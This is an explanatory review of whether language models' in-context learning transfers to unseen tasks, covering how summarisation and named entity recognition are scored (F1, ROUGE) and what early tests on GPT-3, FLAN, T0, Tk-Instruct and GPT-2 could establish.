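# Does in-context learning transfer to unseen tasks? Summarisation, named entity recognition and the evidence needed

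## In-context learning, unseen tasks and how the results are scored

In-context learning means specifying a task entirely in a large language model's input, through an instruction, worked examples or both, without changing the model itself. Language models often do such tasks well without being trained for them specifically, and researchers commonly describe this as transfer to an unseen task. That description is sometimes right, but it is hard to check because a model trained on a large part of the web may have already seen many examples of the task.

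Much of the evidence comes from two tasks, summarisation and named entity recognition (NER). Summarisation means writing a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. NER means marking the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person or organisation. An article has many acceptable summaries, whereas a sentence usually has one correct set of names under given annotation rules, so the two tasks need quite different scores.

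### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous collection of text. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The text contains examples of tasks, even though nobody sorts it by task. Scientific papers open with abstracts, news sites print summaries above their stories, and some web pages contain whole labelled datasets.

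Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, using examples of a chosen task, each an input with its correct output. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), it usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, so that the model will follow instructions for tasks not included in that training.

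In-context learning, a term that comes from the same paper (the one that introduced the model GPT-3), needs no such training. The user writes a prompt, which may contain demonstrations: worked examples, each an input with its correct output. A prompt for NER with one demonstration can look like this:

```
Mark every name in the sentence and give its type:
person, organisation, location or miscellaneous.

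Sentence: U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad.
Names: U.N. (organisation); Ekeus (person); Baghdad (location)

Sentence: Canada 's were the worst performing bonds.
Names:
```

The demonstration is the sentence that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003) used to explain what a named entity is in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*. Their dataset of news stories became the standard test of NER. The closing sentence comes from a prompt in Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. The model continues the text, and a correct continuation is "Canada (location)". Zhang and colleagues' prompt has a stricter output format, in which the model copies out the whole sentence with a tag around each name to show where it begins and ends.

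A summarisation prompt often has no demonstration at all:

```
Summarise the article in one sentence.

Article: Engineers found cracks in the old bridge on Monday.
The council closed it the same evening. Drivers must use the
ring road until spring.
Summary:
```

Prompting without demonstrations is called zero-shot, prompting with a handful is few-shot, and prompting with hundreds or more is many-shot. The amount of text a model can take in at once limits the number of demonstrations. GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens, which left room for about 10 to 100 demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues used up to 500 demonstrations, with models that accept at least 32,000 tokens.

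The difference from fine-tuning is easiest to see in a formula. Given an instruction I, k demonstrations and a new input x, the ideal answer from the model is the output y with the highest value of

P(y | I, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), x)

In-context learning changes only the text that the function P is conditioned on, whereas fine-tuning changes P itself. Nothing from the demonstrations remains in the model afterwards, so they have to go into the prompt again for every new input. A fine-tuned model needs its examples only during training.

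Papers define in-context learning differently. Brown and colleagues counted a bare instruction as a case of it, while *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reserves the term for learning from demonstrations. The survey also notes that "few-shot learning" elsewhere in machine learning means adapting a model's parameters to a few examples. A "few-shot" score can therefore come from a prompt or from a small fine-tuning run, and it is worth checking which. Brown and colleagues left open whether demonstrations teach a model a new task or only help it recognise a familiar one.

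### Five senses of "unseen"

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, that for decades test examples only had to differ from the training examples. Researchers split one collection at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. "Unseen task" suggests much more than that, but how much more varies from paper to paper. At least five things can be new to a model.

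| What is new | Example in NER | Example in summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Further stories from the news agency whose stories supplied the training data | Further articles from the newspaper used in training |
| The dataset | People and places in social media posts, after training on news | Court rulings, after training on news |
| The labels | Dishes and opening hours, after training on people, organisations and places | A list of action points, after training on ordinary summaries |
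| The task format | A list of names, after training on tags inside the sentence | "What happened here?" in place of "Summarise" |
| The input-output rule | Mark a name only if the sentence has an odd number of words | Give the last word of each sentence, in reverse order |

Success on new inputs is the weakest of these results, and it does not establish success on a new dataset. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) tested more than 20 models trained on the 2003 dataset on modern text. The models varied widely in how well they generalised. Pretrained networks such as RoBERTa and T5 showed no loss in performance, but nobody could have known this from the old test set alone.

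The same test can be unseen in different senses for different models in one table. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own extraction model, CALON, which had trained on no labelled examples from any of the test datasets, with several others. One of these, InstructUIE, had trained on the training portions of two of the tests. On the first, a set of restaurant queries, InstructUIE scored 80.9 out of 100, against 66.5 for CALON and between 24.2 and 61.7 for the rest. On the second, about films, it scored 52.8, against 58.1 for CALON. Training on a dataset apparently helped a great deal in the first case but was not enough to beat CALON in the second, so a reader cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

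Wang and colleagues kept the labelled examples of every test dataset out of CALON's training, but those datasets may still share entity types with the training data, which drew on 3.1 million instances from 84 sources. CALON's scores are therefore evidence that the model can handle new datasets, but they do not by themselves show how it would perform on entity types absent from its training. Even comparing type names would not settle whether a type is new, since "company" may be a new word for what the training data called "organisation".

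Skill with new labels also doesn't guarantee skill with a new format. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows how the same exercise, choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, appears in four collections of tasks. In one the correct output is the digit 1, and in the other three it is a full sentence. Such differences can affect performance. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) reports that instruction-tuned models generally beat their untuned counterparts on unseen tasks, but one, T0, was only slightly better. The paper's suspected explanation is that T0's training prompts had a very different style from the test instructions.

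The largest step is from an unfamiliar format to an unfamiliar rule. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give a theoretical reason for keeping the two apart. They treat the model as a reasoner that weighs up which task, of all those in its pretraining, produced the prompt. By Bayes' rule the weight on a task t after reading the prompt is proportional to

π(t) × P(prompt | t)

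where π(t) is the task's share of pretraining. Suppose a speaker of Indian English writes "revert" to mean "reply", a use that pretraining never paired with the task of drafting replies. The task itself is familiar, so each demonstration adds evidence for it. Under the assumptions of the theory, the idealised predictor's error shrinks in proportion to e^(−αN) as the number N of demonstrations grows, with α a positive constant, provided the odd wording stays the same throughout. Now suppose the task was absent from pretraining. Then π(t) is zero, and zero times anything is zero, whatever the number of demonstrations. The only way through, in this account, is to break the task into steps that pretraining did cover.

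This argument assumes an idealised predictor, and real models may behave differently. It still shows why coping with strange wording is poor evidence that a model can learn a strange rule. Rules can also be more or less new. According to *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), training on many similar tasks can push a model towards a specialised solution that works on new tasks only if they belong to the same family.

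Some of the confusion comes from the word "task". Iyer and colleagues use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) uses "task" to mean a general ability that a group of datasets tests. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) counts a dataset as unseen only if instruction tuning included no dataset from any cluster of related tasks it belongs to. If a summarisation dataset is held out from a mix that contains ten other summarisation datasets, it is therefore an unseen task under the first definition but not under the other two.

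Even the strict definition covers only part of a model's training. Iyer and colleagues used about 2 billion tokens for instruction tuning, or 0.6% of the underlying model's pretraining budget. A task excluded from those tokens could still have appeared in the pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues wrote in 2022 that few studies had related the training data of prompted models to their test data, and that the training data of large models was often not public.

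### Scoring names: precision, recall and F1

To score an NER system, researchers compare its predictions with the gold entities, meaning the names and types that human annotators marked. A prediction that matches a gold entity is a true positive (TP), a prediction that matches none is a false positive (FP), and a gold entity that the system failed to match is a false negative (FN). Then:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

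Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of gold entities that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. A system that finds only one in ten of the gold entities and makes no wrong predictions has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two would be 0.55.

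In the 2003 task, and in most work since, a prediction counts only if it matches the gold entity exactly, with the same words and the same type. Take the sentence "Maria Silva of Siemens left New York City for Oslo." It has four gold entities:

| Gold entity | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Silva, person | Maria Silva, person | exact |
| Oslo, location | Oslo, location | exact |
| New York City, location | New York, location | wrong boundary |
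| Siemens, organisation | Siemens, person | wrong type |

Two predictions are true positives. The other two are false positives, and the two gold entities the system missed are false negatives. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.5. A near miss counts against the system twice, once as a wrong prediction and once as a missed entity. If the system had left out its near miss, "New York", its F1 would have been higher, at 4/7, or 0.57.

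Lenient scoring softens this. *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems* (2020) lists four ways of matching from a 2013 competition on drug names, and *ProgGen* (2024) uses a rule that gives half credit for an overlapping span of the right type. Applied to the four predictions above, they give:

| Matching rule | Credit out of 4 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
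| Same words, same type | 2 | 0.5 |
| As above, with half credit for overlapping words and the same type | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Overlapping words, same type | 3 | 0.75 |
| Same words, any type | 3 | 0.75 |
| Overlapping words, any type | 4 | 1.0 |

So the same answers can score anything from 0.5 to 1. The effect in practice is smaller but not negligible. *ProgGen* found a gap between exact and partial F1 of about 3% in general domains and about 10% in specialised ones, where it is harder to decide where a name starts and ends. In *FRaN-X* (2025), a system for analysing framing and narratives, roughly 15–25% of the matches counted only under fuzzy rules, one of which accepts any prediction that contains the gold name or is part of it. Lenient scoring is defensible, since many users will not care whether "City" is inside the tag, but a lenient score for a prompted model is not comparable with a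 strict score for a fine-tuned one.

F1 can be averaged over entity types in two ways. Micro F1 pools the counts for all types and computes one score, which is the 0.5 above. Macro F1 computes a score for each type and then takes the plain average. In the example, persons have one true positive and one false positive, for an F1 of 0.67. Locations have one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, for 0.5. The only organisation was missed, for 0. The macro F1 is (0.67 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.39.

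Micro F1 depends mostly on the common entity types, while macro F1 weights every type equally. In the CoNLL-2003 English test set, "miscellaneous" accounts for 702 of 5,648 entities, about one in eight, but as one of four types it would make up a quarter of a macro average. The two scores can differ much more on tests with many rare types. Entity-level micro F1 with exact matching is the usual choice, and both Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report it.

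### Scoring summaries: ROUGE

No exact match is possible for summaries, and human judgement is expensive. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, cited an estimate that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of one annual competition would take over 3,000 hours. His alternative was to count the words that a generated summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. The basic measure is

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the generated summary) / (all n-grams of the reference)

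An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. A word that occurs twice in the reference counts as two matches only if it occurs at least twice in the generated summary. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall form divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference.

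Lin's example shows why word order needs a separate measure. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares only one pair of adjacent words with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them the same. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second, which reverses who killed whom, 0.5.

ROUGE-1 can score a good summary too low and a bad one too high. Suppose the reference summary for the article about the bridge is "The council closed the old bridge after engineers found cracks", which has ten words. "The city shut an ageing bridge when inspectors discovered fractures" is a good paraphrase, but it shares only "the" and "bridge" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2/10, or 0.2. Swapping two words of the reference gives "The council found the old bridge after engineers closed cracks",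 which is nonsense but scores 1.0 because all ten words match.

| Generated summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city shut an ageing bridge when inspectors discovered fractures | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The council found the old bridge after engineers closed cracks | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.8 |

The nonsense scores better on all three. The example is deliberately extreme, but the weakness is well known. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey that calls ROUGE the most widely used metric, notes that word-overlap measures do not reliably detect whether a summary is faithful to its source. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites studies with different findings on which ROUGE variant agrees best with human judgement. In one study, on scientific articles, ROUGE-3 did better than variants using shorter n-grams, while in another ROUGE-1 did best.

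The formula above measures recall, and *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that recall-based scores may not penalise a summary for being too long. A "summary" that copies the whole 24-word bridge article contains nine of the reference's ten words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.9. Many papers therefore report an F-measure, which combines recall with precision, as F1 does for names. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives both the recall form and the F-measure. The copied article's F-measure is 0.53, which is still well over twice the good paraphrase's 0.2.

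Fine-tuning on a summarisation dataset teaches a model, among other things, how its reference writers tend to phrase and trim their summaries. A prompted model can learn this only from demonstrations, if it is given any. When a fine-tuned model scores higher on ROUGE, the difference may partly reflect a closer match to the references' style, which matters when the scores are used to judge transfer.

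### Four comparisons

A score of 60 on an unseen task may be good or poor, depending on how other methods score. The simplest comparison is with a trivial rule, such as copying an article's opening sentences as its summary. For the 2003 NER task, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder built a lookup rule that tagged only names with a single type in the training data. On English, the rule reached an F1 of 59.61, while the best of the sixteen systems entered reached 88.76 and another, a recurrent neural network, reached 60.15.

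A retrieval baseline is a simple system that finds the labelled examples most similar to a new input and answers by copying their labels or taking a vote among them. If it matches a prompted model that has access to the same examples, the model's score is weak evidence that it learned a task from the prompt. Systems that use retrieval only to choose demonstrations are not retrieval baselines, because a language model still produces the answers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, choose some of their demonstrations with BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words.

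Comparing prompting with a model fine-tuned on the same examples shows whether prompting makes better use of scarce labelled data than training does. Zhang and colleagues include a version of this comparison in their scarce-data tests, fine-tuning BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, on only the 100 to 200 labelled examples available in each domain. The comparison is fair only if the fine-tuned model is trained on every example the prompting system could draw on. When the system retrieves demonstrations for each prompt, that can be the entire training set, even if each prompt contains just a few examples.

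Finally, a model fine-tuned on the full training set indicates what a conventional system achieves with plentiful labelled data. *Super-NaturalInstructions* made this comparison in 2022 and found that its best instruction-tuned model still performed well below a supervised one. A prompted model can score lower than the fine-tuned model and still have transferred some of what it learned to the new task. It can also match the fine-tuned model because its pretraining data included the test data, which none of the four comparisons would reveal.

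## The first tests on tasks left out of training: GPT-3 and instruction-tuned models

Two kinds of early test shaped the claim that language models transfer to unseen tasks. In 2020, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3 exercises that its pretraining text was unlikely to contain. From 2021, several groups instead left whole families of tasks out of a model's fine-tuning and then tested the model on them. The models are long out of date, and their scores matter here mainly for what each kind of test could establish.

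### GPT-3 and the tests meant to be new

Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on more than two dozen existing datasets. They tested it with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one (one-shot) and with as many as would fit in the prompt (few-shot). They drew the demonstrations at random from each dataset's training examples. Where a dataset had separate development examples, they used these to choose the number of demonstrations, so a few-shot score could depend on more labelled data than the prompt contained.

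GPT-3's results were strong for a model without fine-tuning, but uneven. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot, against 60.5% for the best fine-tuned model that also answered without looking up documents. On ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, it did little better than chance. The TriviaQA score is weak evidence about new tasks, since quiz questions with their answers are easy to find on the web. Brown and colleagues therefore added tasks of their own.

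One set consisted of word puzzles. GPT-3 saw a distorted word and had to restore it, with 10,000 words per puzzle type and 100 demonstrations in the few-shot condition. The scores are percentages of words restored:

| Distortion | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Letters scrambled, except the first two and last two | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
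| Letters cycled round | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Letters scrambled, except the first and last | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Word reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues argued that GPT-3 appeared to learn these tasks from the prompt, because it could rarely do them zero-shot and such artificial exercises were unlikely to occur in its training text. They added that they could not confirm this. However, a jump from 8% to 67% could also be expected if the model already had some skill at cleaning up garbled text and the instruction alone failed to bring it out. The last row counts against a strong claim of learning, since a hundred demonstrations of a very simple rule made almost no difference. GPT-3's tokens cover large parts of words, so it never received the letters one by one, which made the task harder, but the same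 difficulty applied to the other four puzzles.

Results on arithmetic were similar. With demonstrations, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers often came from mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which also suggests calculation rather than recall. This is good evidence that the inputs were new, but GPT-3 could still have learned the rule in training, because the web contains plenty of worked sums.

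For the third exercise, the researchers defined a made-up word and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", inventing the past tense. The researchers reported all five sentences they generated, and all were at least plausible. However, five is a very small sample, and nobody scored the sentences independently. Although the words were new, the task may have been familiar from training, because dictionaries contain many definitions followed by example sentences.

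### The overlap check and the authors' doubt

Because GPT-3's training data came largely from a web crawl, Brown and colleagues tried to remove all test examples before training. A bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. To measure the effect of the remaining overlap, they flagged any test example that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the training data, scored GPT-3 again on the remaining "clean" examples and compared the result with the original score.

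The procedure flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed. It flagged over 90% in three reading-comprehension tests, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and its answer. But the score on clean examples fell by 3 percentage points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and by 2.6% on the Winograd test, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. The training data contained 132 of the Winograd puzzles. The paper marks both results with an asterisk.

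Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the clean examples might be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation. A more basic limit is that the check looked only for the test examples themselves, so it could not show whether a task was unseen. A model could pass after reading thousands of other examples of the same task, which later researchers had to look for separately.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is more careful about this than many later accounts of it. It leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a task or recognises it, and describes the possibilities as a spectrum. At one end, the training data contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a known task in a different format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. The paper suggests that word puzzles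 and invented words are the tasks most likely to be learned from scratch, whereas GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining. It adds that the answer may differ from task to task, so a single verdict on in-context learning would be a mistake.

### Leaving out a family of tasks

Instruction tuning allowed a more controlled test. Researchers sort labelled datasets into families, such as translation, sentiment analysis or summarisation. They tune a pretrained model on some of the families, then compare it with the same model without the tuning on a family they left out. If the tuned model does better, the improvement must come from training on the other families.

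*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* describes FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion weights. The researchers sorted 62 datasets into twelve families and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They tuned ten separate models, each without the family it would be tested on. For natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they also left out the paraphrase family because it seemed too similar.

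FLAN improved on its untuned version on most datasets, and its zero-shot scores beat GPT-3's on 20 of 25. That count slightly favours FLAN because, for each dataset, it uses the instruction template that scored best on labelled development examples. FLAN beat its untuned version on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out which words refer to the same thing). In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, the same tuning worsened performance on left-out task families. FLAN could also fail at very simple requests, such as giving the second word of a sentence, when they did not resemble a standard research task.

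*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* trained T0, an 11-billion-weight model, with four task families left out at once: NLI, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The paper reports the median score over many prompt wordings instead of the best one, which makes the results easier to trust. On RTE, a small NLI dataset with two possible answers, accuracy rose from 51.8% for the untuned model to 81.2% for T0. On the first part of ANLI it rose from 32.9% to 44.7%, where guessing gives 33.3%. On word sense disambiguation it rose from 50.2% to only 57.2%, where guessing gives 50%. T0 equalled or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the weights.

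*MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) applied the same design to demonstrations, tuning a 770-million-weight version of GPT-2 on prompts that contained them. Each tuning step used several examples from one training task as demonstrations and adjusted the weights so that the model gave the right output for another example from that task. At test time, the demonstrations came from a task left out of tuning, and the weights stayed fixed. Across seven ways of dividing 142 datasets into training and test tasks, the tuned model did better than the untuned model did with ordinary in-context learning.

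Ye, Beltagy and colleagues (2023), in *FiD-ICL*, followed this procedure closely with other models and T0's left-out tasks. In models with 800 million weights, the best zero-shot score averaged 52.4%, and adding 16 demonstrations in the usual way, one after another in the prompt, raised it only to 53.2%. A variant that encodes each demonstration separately did better. With 3 billion weights it reached 60.0%, against 51.0% zero-shot, while two ways of fine-tuning on the same number of examples gave 61.4% and 63.0%. Replacing the demonstrations' correct labels with random ones made fairly little difference, which is hard to explain if the models were learning a new rule from them.

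*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) used the largest collection of the four, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types. It left twelve types out of training, including NLI, writing titles and tagging keywords. Its model, Tk-Instruct, received a written definition of each new task and two demonstrations. On 119 English tasks it averaged 62.0 on ROUGE-L, against 30.2 for the untuned model. Copying the output of a demonstration scored 28.5, so the untuned model was hardly doing the tasks.

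For summarisation and NER, the four projects provide much less evidence than their headline results suggest:

| Model | Left out of the tuning | Summarisation | NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Ten families, one at a time | In the tuning, not tested | Absent |
| T0 | NLI, coreference, sentence completion, word senses | In the tuning, not tested as a left-out task | Absent |
| MetaICL | Varies: for example question answering, NLI or paraphrase | Not a test task | Not a test task |
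| Tk-Instruct | Twelve types, including title writing and keyword tagging | In the tuning | In the tuning |

FLAN's tuning included eleven summarisation datasets, but the researchers put off testing the task because most articles were too long for the model's input. T0's tuning included five, among them CNN/DailyMail and XSum, two standard news summarisation datasets. A good news summary from T0 is therefore evidence of transfer to new articles, but not to an unseen task. The closest thing to a test of transfer to summarisation or named entity recognition comes from Tk-Instruct, which was trained on both tasks and then tested on titles and keywords.

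### What the design controls for

Pretraining may still have covered the left-out family of tasks. The T0 team noted that many web pages consist only of trivia questions and answers, which amounts to supervised training for question answering, and hypothesised that such material plays a large role in zero-shot performance generally. They searched T0's pretraining text for their test examples and found few or no matches for most tasks, but matches for about 9% of the examples in HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the right continuation of a passage. Like the GPT-3 check, this search covered only the test examples, not other examples of the same task.

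The tuned and untuned models had the same pretraining, so anything they learned about NLI from the web cannot by itself explain the difference between them. Leaving out the NLI family also rules out direct supervised training on NLI during the tuning. The rise from 51.8% to 81.2% on RTE must therefore come from tuning on other tasks, which is a form of transfer. But this does not show that NLI was new to the model, because the tuning may have made an existing ability easier to use.

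How much the result means therefore depends on how separate the task families are, and the researchers disagreed about that. The FLAN team removed paraphrase data before testing NLI. The T0 team kept it, arguing that a paraphrase must hold in both directions while an inference needs to hold in only one, and that almost none of the inferences they checked by hand were also paraphrases. But the T0 team left out sentence completion, partly because it might be too similar to NLI, whereas FLAN's tuning for the NLI test included commonsense tasks that ask for the best ending to a story.

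Task families can share skills even when they are cleanly separated. T0's tuning data left out the coreference family but included Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions require coreference reasoning. The T0 team acknowledged the general problem and said inspecting every question-answering dataset for such examples was impractical.

An experiment by Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Cross-Task Generalization via Retrieval Augmentation*, suggests that the overlap matters in practice. They tested a smaller T0-style model on ten tasks left out of its tuning. For each task, they used a few unlabelled inputs to find related examples in the tuning data, then trained the model a little more on those. Scores rose by about 4 points overall. Choosing examples by similarity of meaning worked hardly better than choosing at random, but choosing them by the model's internal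 representations worked well. The tasks therefore probably had something other than subject matter in common, which could have been a skill, a format or both.

### Learning the task or learning how to answer

Format deserves particular attention, because a model that has the ability but misunderstands the request will score badly. The FLAN team gave an example. Asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, the untuned model carried on in English with a sentence about the dog running after a cat. For a fairer baseline, the researchers gave it GPT-3's prompts, which look more like ordinary text. They also tested it with between three and ten demonstrations, and those scores are revealing:

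| Left-out test | Measure | Untuned, zero-shot | Untuned, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | BLEU | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Romanian to English | BLEU | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| Turning facts into text (WebNLG) | ROUGE-1 | 13.9 | 68.3 | 50.6 |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | Accuracy | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| NLI (ANLI, first part) | Accuracy | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

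BLEU is a word-overlap score for translations. On both translation tests, five demonstrations brought the untuned model to about FLAN's level, so it could already translate, and most of FLAN's apparent gain came from getting the model to do so on request. The two zero-shot columns alone would wrongly suggest that instruction tuning had taught it to translate. In the facts-to-text test, three demonstrations helped much more than the tuning did.

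On NLI, by contrast, demonstrations did not help the untuned model at all, while FLAN gained 8 points. Badly worded answers cannot explain T0's gains either, because the researchers had the model choose the most probable of the permitted answers. Format therefore does not fully explain the gains, but it can still matter under that kind of scoring. On HellaSwag, removing the instructions from the prompt raised T0's accuracy from 33.7% to 57.9%.

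The choice of baseline can change the result just as much. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, T0 scored 90.8% and its untuned version 55.0%, close to chance. FLAN scored 90.6% and its untuned version 90.0%. The comparison is rough because FLAN is more than ten times larger. Still, T0 gained about 36 points from tuning and FLAN less than one, though their final scores were almost the same, so the size of a gain means little without the baseline score.

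Tuning can also teach the wrong format. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on one task at a time and tested it on others. Models tuned on classification typically failed at writing tasks, including news summarisation, even with demonstrations in the prompt. Models tuned on writing tasks generally still managed classification. Training on one-word labels plausibly made the models too ready to give short answers. A model may therefore score poorly on a left-out family of tasks despite having the ability, and a good score doesn't prove that the ability is new.

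### Demonstrations borrowed from another task

The same question arises without tuning when the demonstrations in a prompt come from a different task than the input. Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues tried this in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks* (2024). Their prompts combined labelled examples of a familiar task with an input from the target task, for which the model saw no labelled examples. This could help a user who has plenty of labelled data for older tasks but none for a new one.

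Compared with zero-shot prompting, the borrowed demonstrations improved average performance by 107% for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, 18.6% for the 13-billion version and 3.2% for GPT-3.5. These are relative gains, so the first figure partly reflects a very low starting point. The pattern fits the idea that the demonstrations mainly showed the weaker models what kind of answer to give. They could not have taught the target task's rule, because they contained no examples of it. However, the benefit was larger when the two tasks produced similar activity inside the model, so something more specific than the general layout of a prompt may also have transferred.

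Demonstrations from another task are a useful control when testing transfer. If they help as much as those from the target task, the model probably learns little about the task itself from the target-task demonstrations. In this study, cross-task prompting performed about as well as ordinary few-shot prompting on average.

### Why the test is hard to repeat on current models

Leaving out a task family requires control over the tuning. The FLAN team had to tune a new model for each family, which took about 60 hours per model on 128 processor cores. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model of 2025 or 2026, and a developer who wants a generally useful product has little reason to leave out NER or summarisation. Developers also rarely publish a full list of their tuning data. Without one, a researcher who calls a task "unseen" can only mean that they didn't train the model on it themselves.

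The baseline has also become doubtful. In 2021 an untuned model had been trained on web text but not on instructions. Since then, instruction collections have become part of the web. T0's public collection alone had 2,073 prompt templates for 177 datasets when the paper came out. A newer model may have been trained on such material, or on pages derived from it, during pretraining. Comparing it with its tuned version would then no longer distinguish a model that has trained on the left-out task family from one that has not.

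A researcher can still run the test properly on a model whose pretraining and tuning data are public, by searching the data for examples of the task and removing any found before training. This is expensive, and the result applies to that model, which will usually be smaller than the ones people want to know about. The alternative is to give a current model a task invented after its training ended.

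## News summaries without fine-tuning: from GPT-2 to current models

FLAN and T0 were both trained on summarisation datasets, so neither could show whether a model can summarise without such training. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, comes closer to testing this because it had no instruction tuning and no fine-tuning on summaries. Later models write much better summaries, but they have also had more relevant training, so their success is harder to interpret.

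### GPT-2 and "TL;DR:"

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, only to predict the next token in about 8 million web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues put a CNN/DailyMail article in the prompt, added "TL;DR:" and let the model write 100 tokens. They used the first three sentences of the output as the summary.

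"TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read", and internet users put it before a short version of a long post. Reddit users did this often enough that researchers turned their posts into a summarisation dataset in 2017. GPT-2 was trained on the pages that Reddit linked to, not on the posts, but it had evidently learned what the label means. Removing the label from the prompt lowered the average of the three ROUGE scores from 21.4 to 15.0.

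| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system trained on the dataset | 41.2 | 18.7 | 38.3 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.4 | 17.7 | 36.6 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.3 | 8.3 | 26.6 |
| Three random sentences of the article | 28.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 21.6 | 4.0 | 19.5 |

Reporters put the main facts first, so copying an article's first three sentences is a strong baseline for news, and it came within two points of the best trained system. GPT-2 scored far below this baseline and about the same as three sentences picked at random. Radford and colleagues thought its outputs resembled summaries but noted that they often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. A little labelled data would have helped more than the prompt did. In *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* (2019), another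 pretrained language model reached a ROUGE-2 of 13.1 after fine-tuning on 3,000 articles, 1% of the training set.

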